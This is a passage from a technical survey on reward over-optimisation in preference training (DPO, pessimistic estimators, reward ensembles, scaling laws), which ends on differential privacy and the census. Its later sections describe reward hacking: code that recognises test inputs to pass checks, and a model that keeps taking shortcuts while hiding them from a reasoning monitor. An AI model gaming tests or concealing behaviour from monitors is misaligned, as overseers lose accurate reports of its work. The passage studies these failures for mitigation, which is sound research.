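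Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without a separate reward model. For any reward r and KL penalty of strength β, the best policy is proportional to π_ref(a|x) exp(r(x, a)/β). Solving for the reward gives

r(x, a) = β log( π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x) ) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The last term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. DPO therefore replaces the rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula with β times the log ratios, and adjusts the policy itself to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. With β = 0.1, a policy that starts at π_ref has to increase the probability of response a relative to response b by a factor of about 22,000 to express a 73% preference for a.

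### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, applied lower confidence bounds to preference data. They assume that the true reward is θᵀφ(x, a), where φ is a list of d known features and θ a list of unknown weights. The features could be the outputs of a language model's last hidden layer, provided that training leaves them fixed. The method has three steps:

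1. Find the maximum-likelihood weights.
2. Form a confidence set of all weights whose predicted reward gaps, on the recorded pairs, are within w of those from step 1. (The distance is the root of the average squared difference.)
3. Score each policy by its lowest average reward over this set, and choose the policy with the highest score.

With n comparisons, the set contains the true weights with probability at least 1 − δ if w is a constant times √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)), where γ depends on how large rewards can be. This formula assumes that the recorded pairs vary in every direction that matters, and the paper adds a small correction when they don't.

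The minimum in step 3 has a simple formula. It is the policy's estimated reward minus wκ, where κ is the coverage term:

κ(π) = ‖ Σ^(−1/2) (average features of π's responses − v) ‖.

Here z is the difference between the two responses' features, Σ is the average of zzᵀ over the recorded pairs, and v is a fixed reference point, such as the most common features in the data. The chosen policy falls short of any other policy π by at most 2wκ(π), by the two-line argument for bandits.

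An example from *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024), a follow-up by the same researchers, shows how the coverage term works. Three responses have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The data compare the first response with the second 1,000 times and with the third only once. With the first response as the reference point, κ is about 1 for the second and 32 for the third, so the third's penalty is about 32 times as large.

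But there is a 27% chance that the third response wins its only comparison. The maximum-likelihood reward for it is then infinite, and subtracting a finite penalty makes no difference. The proof therefore requires bounded rewards. If no reward can exceed M in size, then 1/γ is 2 + exp(M) + exp(−M), or about 150 for M = 5. This factor is large because comparisons provide little information about the size of the reward gap when one response almost always wins.

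This makes the bound vacuous in realistic cases. With 4,096 features, a million comparisons, M = 5 and the unknown constant set to 1, w is about 9.6. Even if κ is only 1, the bound allows a loss of 19, but no policy can lose more than 10.

The theory shows that pessimism can be necessary. Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem with four actions in which the plain maximum-likelihood rule has an average loss of at least 0.1, no matter how many comparisons it uses. The pessimistic rule's loss shrinks at a rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. Simulations of this problem with up to 500 comparisons matched these results, but the paper did not test a language model.

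It also conceded that the algorithm may not be directly implementable with neural networks, and suggested the usual KL penalty as one substitute. In the 2024 follow-up, Zhu and colleagues say that neural reward models may be unbounded and that finding exact confidence intervals for them is difficult and computationally demanding, which "prevents the practical use of pessimistic MLE" (maximum-likelihood estimation).

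They proposed a heuristic substitute that mixes each recorded label with the reward model's current prediction after every pass through the data. Rare comparisons hardly affect the predictions, so their labels drift towards 50% and lose influence. They tested it on reward models of up to 3 billion parameters, using a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the source of the true reward. The true reward kept rising during policy training, whereas with ordinary reward models it began to fall within a few thousand steps. They did not prove a bound on the loss of a policy trained this way.

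### From a worst-case reward to an imitation term

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, did without a confidence set. Their method solves

max over π of ( min over r of [ loss(r) + η( E_π[r] − E_base[r] − βKL(π ‖ π_ref) ) ] ).

The loss measures how badly the reward r fits the recorded choices. E_π[r] is the average reward of π's responses, and E_base[r] is the same average for a baseline policy, which could be the distribution of preferred responses in the data. The imaginary opponent chooses a reward that fits the data well but gives π a low average compared with the baseline.

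Nobody can solve this game directly for a language model, but it simplifies in three steps:

1. Under suitable conditions, the maximum and minimum can change places.
2. For a fixed r, the best policy then has the closed form that DPO uses.
3. Putting DPO's expression for the reward into the objective cancels almost everything in the η term. What remains is ηβ times the average of −log π(a|x) over the baseline's responses.

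The result is DPO's loss plus an ordinary supervised loss for imitating the baseline. Two methods had used similar loss terms before this proof existed.

In a small example, a prompt has three possible responses, a, b and c, and the data contain one comparison, in which a beat b. DPO's loss is lowest when b has probability zero, however the policy divides the remaining probability between a and c. A policy that gives c half the time can therefore have the lowest loss, even if c is the worst response. With the imitation term added, the loss is lowest only when the policy always gives a.

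The proof assumes that the true reward is in the class of candidate rewards and lies between 0 and some R. The data must also cover the policy to match, as measured by a coefficient C. The loss is then at most about

0.61 (1 + exp(R))² (C² + 1) √( log(K/δ) / N ),

where N is the number of comparisons and K the number of functions needed to approximate the class. If R is 5, C is 1 and the logarithm is 100, the bound falls below the largest possible loss only with about three billion comparisons. One of the data sets in the paper's experiments has about 60,000 prompts.

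The swap in step 1 also needs a class of rewards with a property close to convexity. Linear functions have it, but neural networks of a fixed design generally don't. The implementation finds its policy by gradient descent, which isn't guaranteed to reach the minimum. Liu and colleagues chose η by comparing results on held-out prompts instead of computing it from the theorem.

### Chi-squared regularisation

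DPO's log ratio comes from the KL penalty, which is a weak restraint on rare responses. Suppose the reference policy gives some response with probability 0.000001, and training lifts it to 0.5. The KL divergence is then only about 6.2 (in natural-log units, or nats). The chi-squared divergence averages the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(a)² / π_ref(a) − 1.

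For the same change, it is about 250,000.

If the recorded responses came from π_ref, this divergence gives a coverage coefficient, C = 1 + χ², and the error in a policy's estimated average reward is at most √(C × the mean squared error on the data). With a mean squared error of 0.01, the estimate is off by at most 0.2 for a policy with C = 4. For the policy that raised the probability of the rare response, the bound is 50, which is too large to be useful. In long sequential problems a learner can't determine C from the data, but here it can compute the probability that π_ref gives each response, so it can penalise C directly.

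Huang and colleagues made preference training provably pessimistic in 2024 with chi-squared preference optimisation, which adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. The method replaces β log ρ in DPO with β(ρ + log ρ), where ρ is the ratio π/π_ref.

Suppose β is 0.1 and the learned reward wrongly rates a one-in-a-million response 10 points above all others. With the KL penalty alone, the best policy gives this response almost every time. With both penalties, ρ is only about 96, so the response's probability stays near 0.0001. But the penalties limit a rare response just as much when it deserves its high reward.

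*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) proves that the loss is at most of order exp(2R) √(C log(|Π|/δ) / N), where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. The user has to know C when setting the penalty to get this rate; otherwise, C replaces √C in the bound. The guarantee also requires that the candidate policies include the solution of the ideal problem and that the data come from π_ref.

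The factor exp(2R) is again very large, about 485 million at R = 10, the value Barla and colleagues used when they ran the method. Even if every other factor were 1, the bound would rule out nothing with fewer than two quadrillion comparisons. Barla and colleagues mention a conjecture that no offline method can avoid exponential growth in R.

### Pessimism in the reward model

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, argue that penalties on distance from the reference policy are too pessimistic, because they exclude good policies that happen to be far away. They make the reward model pessimistic instead, so that the policy needs no penalty. Their method, pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET), starts from an ordinary reward model and repeats two steps:

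1. For each prompt, sample 64 responses from a base policy and keep the one with the highest current reward. This is best-of-n sampling, with n = 64.
2. Adjust the reward model to lower the rewards of these winners relative to the reference policy's responses, while still predicting the recorded comparisons well.

The first step solves the maximization half of the minimax problem exactly, because among all policies that pick the best of 64 samples by some reward, the one that uses the current reward scores highest on that reward. The minimization half is a search over neural networks by gradient descent, which may not find the minimum.

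Like the result for Liu and colleagues' basic game, the theorem assumes that the true reward is bounded and lies in the reward class, and that the data cover the policy to be matched. It bounds how far best-of-n sampling with the pessimistic reward can fall short of any other best-of-n policy that the data cover.

But Xu and colleagues' main results come from training a policy on the pessimistic reward with PPO and no KL penalty, which the theorem doesn't cover. Picking the best of 64 samples can make a response at most 64 times as likely as under the base policy, so the KL divergence from that policy can't exceed log 64, or about 4.2. The PPO policy's divergence from the reference policy was much larger, at 114.

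### When the source of the responses is unknown

The assumption that the data come from the reference policy is often false. UltraFeedback, a widely used preference data set, contains responses from many models. Some of these models, such as GPT-4, are proprietary, so outsiders can't compute the probabilities of their responses.

Barla and colleagues simulated a case with three responses. The best response made up 93% of the data, but the reference policy gave it a probability of only 0.025%. Because the best response was rare under the reference policy, the chi-squared method treated it as uncertain and rejected it. DPO failed too, because it sometimes overrated a response with few comparisons.

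Their alternative, PEPO, needs no knowledge of where the data came from. It works like this:

1. Split the comparisons into L separate parts and train a DPO-style policy on each. The policies share one frozen language model and differ only in small sets of added weights.
2. Shift each policy's estimates downwards, as if every response had lost two extra comparisons with each rival it has met. A response that won its only comparison then has an estimated win rate of 1/3 instead of 1.
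3. Give each response the lowest probability that any of the L policies assigns to it, after a correction that puts the policies on a common scale. Then rescale the results to add up to 1.

For any pair of responses, the chance that all L estimates are too high is at most exp(−2L/7). With enough policies, the lowest estimate is very likely to be a lower bound for every pair at once. Barla and colleagues prove that the loss then depends only on how well the data cover the policy that training aims to match. Their proof, like the others, assumes that the true reward is bounded.

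However, the theorem applies only when one can list all prompts and responses in a table. It requires L = 3.5 log(|X||A|²/δ) policies, where |X| and |A| are the numbers of prompts and responses. With δ = 0.05, one prompt with 20 possible answers requires 32 policies, while one prompt with 1,024-token responses from a vocabulary of 32,000 requires more than 70,000. The loss bound also grows in proportion to |A|, so it is vacuous for ordinary text.

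The experiments used two to four policies. With three policies, the formula allows a 42% chance for each pair that even the lowest estimate is too high. The implementation also uses a constant shift instead of one based on counts, and takes the minimum at each token instead of over whole responses. The exact version draws a response from one policy and often must reject it and try again. On one type of processor, it needed about 80 hours for a benchmark of 805 prompts, compared with 1.25 hours for the token version. Barla and colleagues show that the token version is even more pessimistic, but they do not prove how fast its loss falls with more data.

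### Measured gains

Xu and colleagues compared most of these methods on two tasks, using the same 1-billion-parameter model. The first task was to summarise online posts, and another language model judged the summaries against human-written ones. The second was to continue film reviews in a positive tone, where the true reward was known. They used only a quarter of the usual data for the second task, which should favour methods that allow for uncertainty.

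| Method | Summaries preferred to human ones | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 25.6% | 89.6% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 40.2% | 91.8% |
| DPO | 38.8% | 95.0% |
| DPO with imitation term | 34.0% | 93.5% |
| Chi-squared method | 39.2% | 92.8% |
| PET, then PPO without KL penalty | 40.8% | 98.3% |

The pessimistic reward clearly prevented over-optimisation on the summaries. PPO without a KL penalty scored 7.2% with the ordinary reward model and 40.8% with the pessimistic one. But the KL penalty had already raised the score to 40.2%, so the pessimistic reward mostly matched that heuristic. It helped more with best-of-64 sampling, which the theorem does cover, raising the score from 32.0% to 39.2%. It also clearly helped on the film reviews. The imitation term and the chi-squared penalty gave no consistent gain over plain DPO.

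Liu and colleagues found a gain from the imitation term in two models of about 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 rated responses from the version trained with the term above those from plain DPO in 56% of cases for one model and 54% for the other. Each figure comes from 150 prompts, so the margin of error is about eight percentage points and either result could be due to chance. The versions trained with the term also scored slightly higher on two larger benchmarks.

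PEPO has the strongest results on larger models. When Barla and colleagues trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for several epochs (passes through the data), DPO's win rate against the initial model rose at first and then dropped sharply, but PEPO's levelled off if L was large enough. PEPO also performed well with a 34-billion-parameter model, the largest in any of these papers. The next table shows win rates against the initial model at each method's best epoch.

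| Model | PEPO | Chi-squared method | DPO with imitation term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

These data came from UltraFeedback, so one of the chi-squared method's assumptions did not hold. Unlike in Liu and colleagues' experiments, the version with the imitation term copied rejected responses as well as preferred ones, which probably made it weaker. Choosing the best epoch also required running the benchmark on every saved version of the model. Barla and colleagues found that the obvious alternative, stopping DPO when its loss on held-out comparisons is lowest, selects a worse version.

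## What limits over-optimisation in practice

Barla and colleagues saw DPO's win rate rise and then drop as training continued. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) had reported the same pattern for policies optimised against a separate reward model. Human judgements were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so the OpenAI researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of these comparisons. When they optimised a policy against a proxy, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Developers mostly limit over-optimisation with heuristic substitutes for the pessimistic methods of the last section.

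### The measured curve

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence of the optimised policy from the initial one. Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold reward closely fits

- d(a − bd) for best-of-n sampling
- d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning with PPO.

The constant a sets the initial climb, and b sets how strongly over-optimisation counteracts it. The researchers found both formulas by trial and error. They chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 responses (a divergence of about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 responses (10 nats).

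For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.4, it peaks at about 1.8, at a KL divergence of about 20, and falls back to zero at a divergence of about 148.

Larger proxies had a smaller b and a higher peak. More comparisons also helped, but a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 was hardly better than chance. Policy size mattered less, since policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, though, and *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) also lists a finding that more capable agents often exploit badly specified rewards.

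Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, when quality is measured by GPT-4's judgements. Correcting for response length did not remove the problem.

More recent work asks how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, assume that the true rewards of responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. They prove that a policy's average gain is then at most

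σ √( 2 min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) ),

where K is the policy's KL divergence from the initial one, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. The K term holds because moving a normal average by more than σ√(2K) requires a larger divergence. The M term holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the best of that many normal draws is only about σ√(2 log(2pM)) above average.

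This bound applies to any way of using the comparisons, including pessimistic ones. It also suggests how far to optimise, because a divergence well above log(pM) brings no further benefit and risks over-optimisation. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, which gives the highest limit, the limit is about 13 nats.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As they increased M from 600 to 300,000, the peak gain closely followed √log M. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57% for a straight line in M. But log M without the square root explained 99.0%, so the two curves fit almost equally well. Returns diminish quickly under either one. Multiplying M by 500 over this range increases √log M by only 40%. The tests used best-of-n sampling and reweighted samples, and the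 law has not yet been tested on trained policies.

### KL penalties and early stopping

A KL penalty towards the reference policy serves as a substitute for a coverage penalty. It discourages responses that the reference policy would be unlikely to produce, without estimating how uncertain the reward of any particular response is.

Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like early stopping. With or without it, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, although the penalised policy had a higher proxy score at the same distance. They warned that this result could be sensitive to their training settings, but left the penalty out of all their other experiments.

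Developers stop training early instead of relying on a proved limit on how far the policy can safely move. It is hard to know when to stop because they can't observe the true reward. A KL divergence that is safe for one method may not be safe for another, because reinforcement learning uses much more of it than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same gain. In Barla and colleagues' tests of DPO, stopping when the loss on held-out comparisons was lowest failed. According to DeepSeek's report on its R1 model (2025), the developers used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking, where the model exploits flaws in the reward.

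A penalty strong enough to prevent over-optimisation can also prevent useful learning. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) made a quarter of the labels wrong in its experiments to imitate disagreement between human judges. With a single reward model, eliminating over-optimisation took a KL penalty weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the final gold score.

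### When rare errors are enormous

Even a very small KL divergence doesn't guarantee a good policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the learned reward as true quality plus an error, and shows that the outcome depends on how often very large errors occur. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error larger than t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

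Suppose that, under the reference policy, the error in the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t². Errors above one million then occur once in a trillion responses. A new policy could produce them once in 100,000 responses and otherwise act like the reference policy. Its average reward would be at least 10 higher, but its KL divergence from the reference policy would be only about 0.00015 nats. Rarer and larger errors could give the same gain with even less divergence. If the probability were e^(−t) instead, gaining 10 this way would require a divergence of nearly 10 nats, however large the errors.

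Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. If true quality is light-tailed, these policies are in the limit no better than the reference policy. But if true quality and the error in the reward are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper bound, weakening the KL penalty lets true quality rise without limit.

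The theorem shows that bad policies exist near the reference policy, but it doesn't show that training will find them. In tests of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, most of the evidence suggested light tails. The tests also included a search for texts to which the larger model gave extreme rewards. A policy that used the highest-scoring text 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats, but its average reward would rise by only about 0.02. This failure was therefore not a practical threat for the models tested, and a bounded reward rules it out. However, the errors of real reward models are probably not independent of quality, so the favourable theorem doesn't cover those models.

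### When the reference policy is only a prediction

A KL penalty also relies on the reference policy being safe. For a language model, the reference policy is usually a prediction of what people would write. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why a policy that stays close to this prediction may not stay close to what people would actually write.

In an unfamiliar situation, a careful predictor has to assign some probability to behaviour that the people it predicts would never choose. Suppose it assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a simple pattern, such as never replying. Once the pattern has begun, the predictor assigns a high probability to its continuing. A policy can therefore adopt the pattern for a total penalty of about log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, however long the episode lasts.

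The formal result concerns an ideal Bayesian predictor that considers every computable explanation of the data and gives shorter programs more weight. The proof works like this:

1. Take any program that predicts the people's behaviour. Write a variant that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and then pursues the highest reward.
2. The data can't distinguish the two, because they have agreed on everything so far.
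3. If the variant is only slightly longer, the predictor must give it a substantial share of the original's weight.
4. A policy that waits for the event and then pursues reward therefore has a small KL divergence from the predictor.

More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events rarer. The researchers prove that this happens extremely slowly.

Nobody can run such a predictor, so the idea was tested on Mixtral, an open language model. A copy of Mixtral was trained to play a teacher, with a reward for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies. A hard limit kept its KL divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation. With 20 nats, the policy learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing too, and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. Starting this pattern used much of the allowed divergence, but continuing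 it used very little. GPT-3.5 judged the original model's conversations better than the 20-nat policy's in 89% of comparisons and better than the 10-nat policy's in 85%.

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic reference policy, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible explanation assigns to it. If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, a policy within a given KL divergence of the pessimistic reference is at least as close to the people's actual behaviour. These lowest probabilities can add up to less than 1, in which case the agent asks a person for help with probability equal to the shortfall. The pessimistic reference restores a guarantee, but nobody knows how to compute it exactly for a language model. PEPO applies a similar idea on a much smaller scale by taking the minimum over two to four policies.

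### Reward ensembles

An ensemble of reward models stands in for the confidence set in pessimistic maximum likelihood. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by about 30% when the labels were correct and about 75% when a quarter were wrong. The two pessimistic rules showed no over-optimisation, but the plain average did when labels were wrong. With PPO, the pessimistic rules reduced over-optimisation without eliminating it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance, whereas a single reward model needed a weight of 0.2.

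These tests again used a gold reward model instead of people. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data and got less encouraging results. They pretrained five models and fine-tuned each one five times, which let them compare two kinds of ensemble. The table covers summaries chosen by best-of-n sampling with 3-billion-parameter reward models, and shows how often a larger reward model preferred them to summaries from the initial policy.

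| Reward used to choose the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Average of five models with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Average of five models with different pretraining | 90.0% |

Separate pretraining helped because models that shared pretraining also shared many errors. But it takes a lot of compute, and *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) instead gives one network three output layers. This performed about as well as three complete reward models in a test with a gold model. Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that output layers this closely related would miss more errors on human data.

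In the tests, averaging the reward models' scores was usually among the best ways to combine them, while taking the lowest score was generally worse. Taking the lowest score also requires a correction, because comparisons between responses determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. If two reward models use different constants, one may give a lower score only because its constant is lower.

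Even reward models that were pretrained separately overrated some of the same flaws. Training an assistant to be helpful raised the share of answers written as lists from about 8% in the human data to roughly 50%. Summaries became twice as long when the reward measured quality, and shorter, with fewer numbers, when it measured factual accuracy. Every member of the ensemble gave these changes higher scores, so using the lowest score could not prevent them. Optimisation moves the policy towards responses that all the members overrate.

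### One formula for several heuristics

The ways of combining an ensemble's scores look unrelated, but Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive them from one worst-case problem. Let p be the distribution of possible rewards for a response. An imaginary opponent may replace p with any distribution Q, but pays β times the KL divergence of Q from p. The effective reward is then

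min over Q of ( E_Q[r] + βKL(Q ‖ p) ) = −β log E_p[ exp(−r/β) ].

When β is very large, the opponent can't move away from p, and the result is the average. When β approaches zero, the opponent can choose the lowest possible reward. If p is a normal distribution, the formula gives exactly

mean − variance / (2β).

If eight members of an ensemble give a response a reward of 4 and two give it 0, the mean is 3.2 and the variance is 2.56.

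| β | Exact effective reward | Mean − variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.06 | 3.07 |
| 1 | 1.54 | 1.92 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −9.60 |

With β = 0.1, the normal approximation is far below the lowest score that any member gave.

The derivation also appears to remove a setting, because it uses the same β for the opponent and for the KL penalty on the policy. But Hahami and colleagues chose this "for simplicity", and they note that the two coefficients do different jobs and need not be equal. A KL weight of 0.01 would multiply the variance by 50, whereas Coste and colleagues got their best results in best-of-n sampling with a multiplier of 0.5. (Best-of-n sampling has no KL weight, so this is only a rough comparison.)

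The mathematics does not require pessimism either. A Bayesian version of the derivation adds variance/(2β) to the mean, so uncertainty makes a response more attractive. A designer who wants protection from reward hacking has to choose to subtract this term instead.

The formula shows what each heuristic assumes, but it can't correct a wrong p. If all ten members had given a bad, list-formatted answer a reward of 4, the variance would be zero and the effective reward would be 4 for every β. The derivation therefore doesn't resolve Eisenstein and colleagues' objection. It doesn't resolve Cohen and colleagues' objection either, because the problem they identify is in the reference policy.

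### Fresh comparisons

Developers can also collect new human comparisons of the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model on them. Of these remedies, this comes closest to restoring the proofs' assumption that the data cover what the policy does, at least until further training changes the policy.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate that if developers divide a total distance d into k equal rounds and retrain the reward model after each, the gold reward rises by bd log k. In the earlier invented example, four rounds would raise the gain at a divergence of 20 from 1.8 to about 4.3. This calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The actual benefit may be smaller, since the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation but brings diminishing gains.

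### Rewards checked by program

For some tasks, a program can compute the reward instead of a learned model, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or by running tests on code. This removes the statistical problem that pessimism addresses, because the reward is no longer estimated. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, with rewards for correct answers and the required format. Its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to over 70%. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models partly because it had found them prone to reward hacking in large runs.

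Checkable rewards also weaken the case for a reference policy, and technical reports from 2025 differ on whether to keep one. DeepSeek kept the KL penalty when training R1-Zero, but gave it a weight of only 0.001 and replaced the reference policy with the current one every 400 steps. The penalty therefore slowed the policy's drift but didn't keep it near its starting point. DAPO's developers dropped the penalty because a model that learns long reasoning has to move far from where it began. Mistral dropped it for its Magistral models, reporting that the policy moved far from its starting point even with the penalty and that running a reference copy wasn't worth the computation.

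A program checks only what its author thought to test. If a coding task has five tests, a model can pass by writing code that recognises the five inputs and prints the expected outputs. The program then computes the reward exactly as specified. The error is in the specification, and neither an ensemble nor more data from the same tests would reveal it.

### Monitoring for reward hacking

Developers can monitor training for signs of over-optimisation instead of measuring the true reward, for example by looking for unusual responses. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model to discard information that doesn't help to predict preferences. They then measure how far each response lies, in the model's internal representation, from the policy's responses before reinforcement learning. They flag a response if a distance that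 large would have a probability below 1% under a normal distribution. A rising share of flagged responses is a sign that developers should stop training or change its settings.

Miao and colleagues found that hacked responses consistently stood out in this way across four language models and 15 data sets. But they used GPT-4 to label responses as hacked, so the result may not extend to hacks that GPT-4 would miss.

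Developers can also look for hacking in the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, where it may openly discuss a shortcut. This check becomes less reliable if training also acts on the reasoning, which makes it a new proxy to optimise. For example, if developers penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty either by no longer taking shortcuts or by taking as many as before without mentioning them.

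## Guarantees that held in large-scale use

Some guarantees cover widely used systems, including some that learn from data. A prominent one is differential privacy, which limits what a trained model can reveal about any one record. The usual remedies for over-optimisation, by contrast, have no proof that covers the finished model.

### Differential privacy

Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, give the standard definition. A randomised method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

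Pr[ M(D) in O ] ≤ e^ε × Pr[ M(D′) in O ] + δ

for every set of outcomes O and every two data sets D and D′ that differ by one record. Smaller values of ε and δ mean more privacy. If ε is 2 and δ is negligible, an outcome with a 1% chance when a patient's record is absent has at most a 7.4% chance when it is present.

The guarantee is fully worst-case because it holds for every data set and every attacker. Its proof requires only that the training program do what the proof describes, with no assumptions about where the data came from or how people will behave.

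For neural networks, that program is usually a version of DP-SGD, from *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016):

1. Put each training example in the batch with a small fixed probability.
2. Compute each example's gradient, which is the change it would make to the network's parameters. If the gradient is longer than a threshold C, shrink it to length C.
3. Add up the gradients, and add random noise with standard deviation σC to the total for each parameter.
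4. Divide by the batch size, update the network and repeat, keeping account of the privacy lost at each step.

Clipping with C = 1 scales the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, down to (0.6, 0.8). No single example can then change the sum of the gradients by more than 1, and the noise hides changes of that size.

Private training adds noise to the sum of the gradients, and this noise matters less when the batch is large. *VaultGemma* (2025), the technical report on Google's 1-billion-parameter model, gives an average batch of about 518,000 text sequences and a noise multiplier σ of 0.61. The noise then has a length of about 19,000C, where C is the maximum length of one sequence's gradient, while the gradients can add up to 518,000C if they all point in the same direction. With a batch of 1,000, the same noise would be at least 19 times as long as the sum of the gradients. According to Google's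 announcement by Sinha and McKenna (2025), the best design for private training is therefore a much smaller model with much larger batches than usual.

VaultGemma's guarantee has ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The table shows how much this lowered its benchmark scores.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B (not private) | GPT-2 1.5B (2019, not private) |
|---|---|---|---|
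| ARC-E, school science | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag, everyday situations | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA, factual recall | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and McKenna estimate that VaultGemma is roughly five years of progress behind non-private models. Private training may not account for the whole gap, since VaultGemma was trained on the data mixture of the older Gemma 2. But Google's researchers found no memorisation when they prompted VaultGemma with the beginnings of about a million training samples, while every non-private Gemma model reproduced some of its training text.

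The guarantee protects single sequences, but the training mixture included some documents up to seven times. For seven copies together, the guarantee weakens to ε = 14, which allows an outcome to become 1.2 million times as likely. Facts that appear in many different sequences have no meaningful protection either, but the model could not learn anything without such facts.

Private training also makes models state more falsehoods. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia articles newer than its original training data. When the model wrote about AI topics, the articles supported 37.7% of its claims after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% after private fine-tuning at ε = 16, and 31.6% at ε = 8. The model had scored 32.9% before fine-tuning, so at ε = 8 it showed no sign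 of having learned the new facts.

A year after VaultGemma's release, Ramesh and colleagues still used it as their example of private pretraining. Private fine-tuning has reached larger models. *JAX-Privacy* (2026) reports that Google has privately fine-tuned models with several billion parameters on thousands of machines. But the guarantee from private fine-tuning covers only the fine-tuning data.

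Small models with a differential privacy guarantee are used in everyday products. By 2023, all the neural networks that suggest the next word in Google's phone keyboard had this guarantee, and *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) announced that all future launches of the keyboard's language models would require it. *Differential Privacy Configurations Comparative Analysis* (2025) lists an ε of 4.79 for the English keyboard and 1 for a feature of Apple's Photos app.

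The premise about the program can still fail. Wang and colleagues point out that many published proofs leave out the division in step 4. If a program divides by a number that depends on the size of the data set, the spread of the noise differs by about 0.1% between data sets of 1,000 and 1,001 records. An attacker who sees 100 million noisy values can measure the spread to within about 0.01%, which is precise enough to detect that difference. In audits on small data sets, each of the four published methods tested leaked more than its stated guarantee allowed. Programmers can find and correct this kind of error by reading the code, but not a wrong premise about the world.

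### The census adopts noise and drops it

The 2020 United States census was a far more public test of differential privacy. From 1990 to 2010, the Census Bureau protected people mainly by swapping details between records. It then discovered that outsiders could use the published tables to reconstruct individual records, which federal law requires it to keep confidential. Desfontaines writes in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that the Bureau chose differential privacy for 2020 because it kept the statistics more useful than the other methods that stopped this attack.

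The Census Bureau (2021) set ε at 17.14 for the data on persons. This allows one person's data to make an outcome up to 28 million times as likely, so the formal guarantee was almost meaningless. In practice, the noise added to the data protected people by defeating known attacks.

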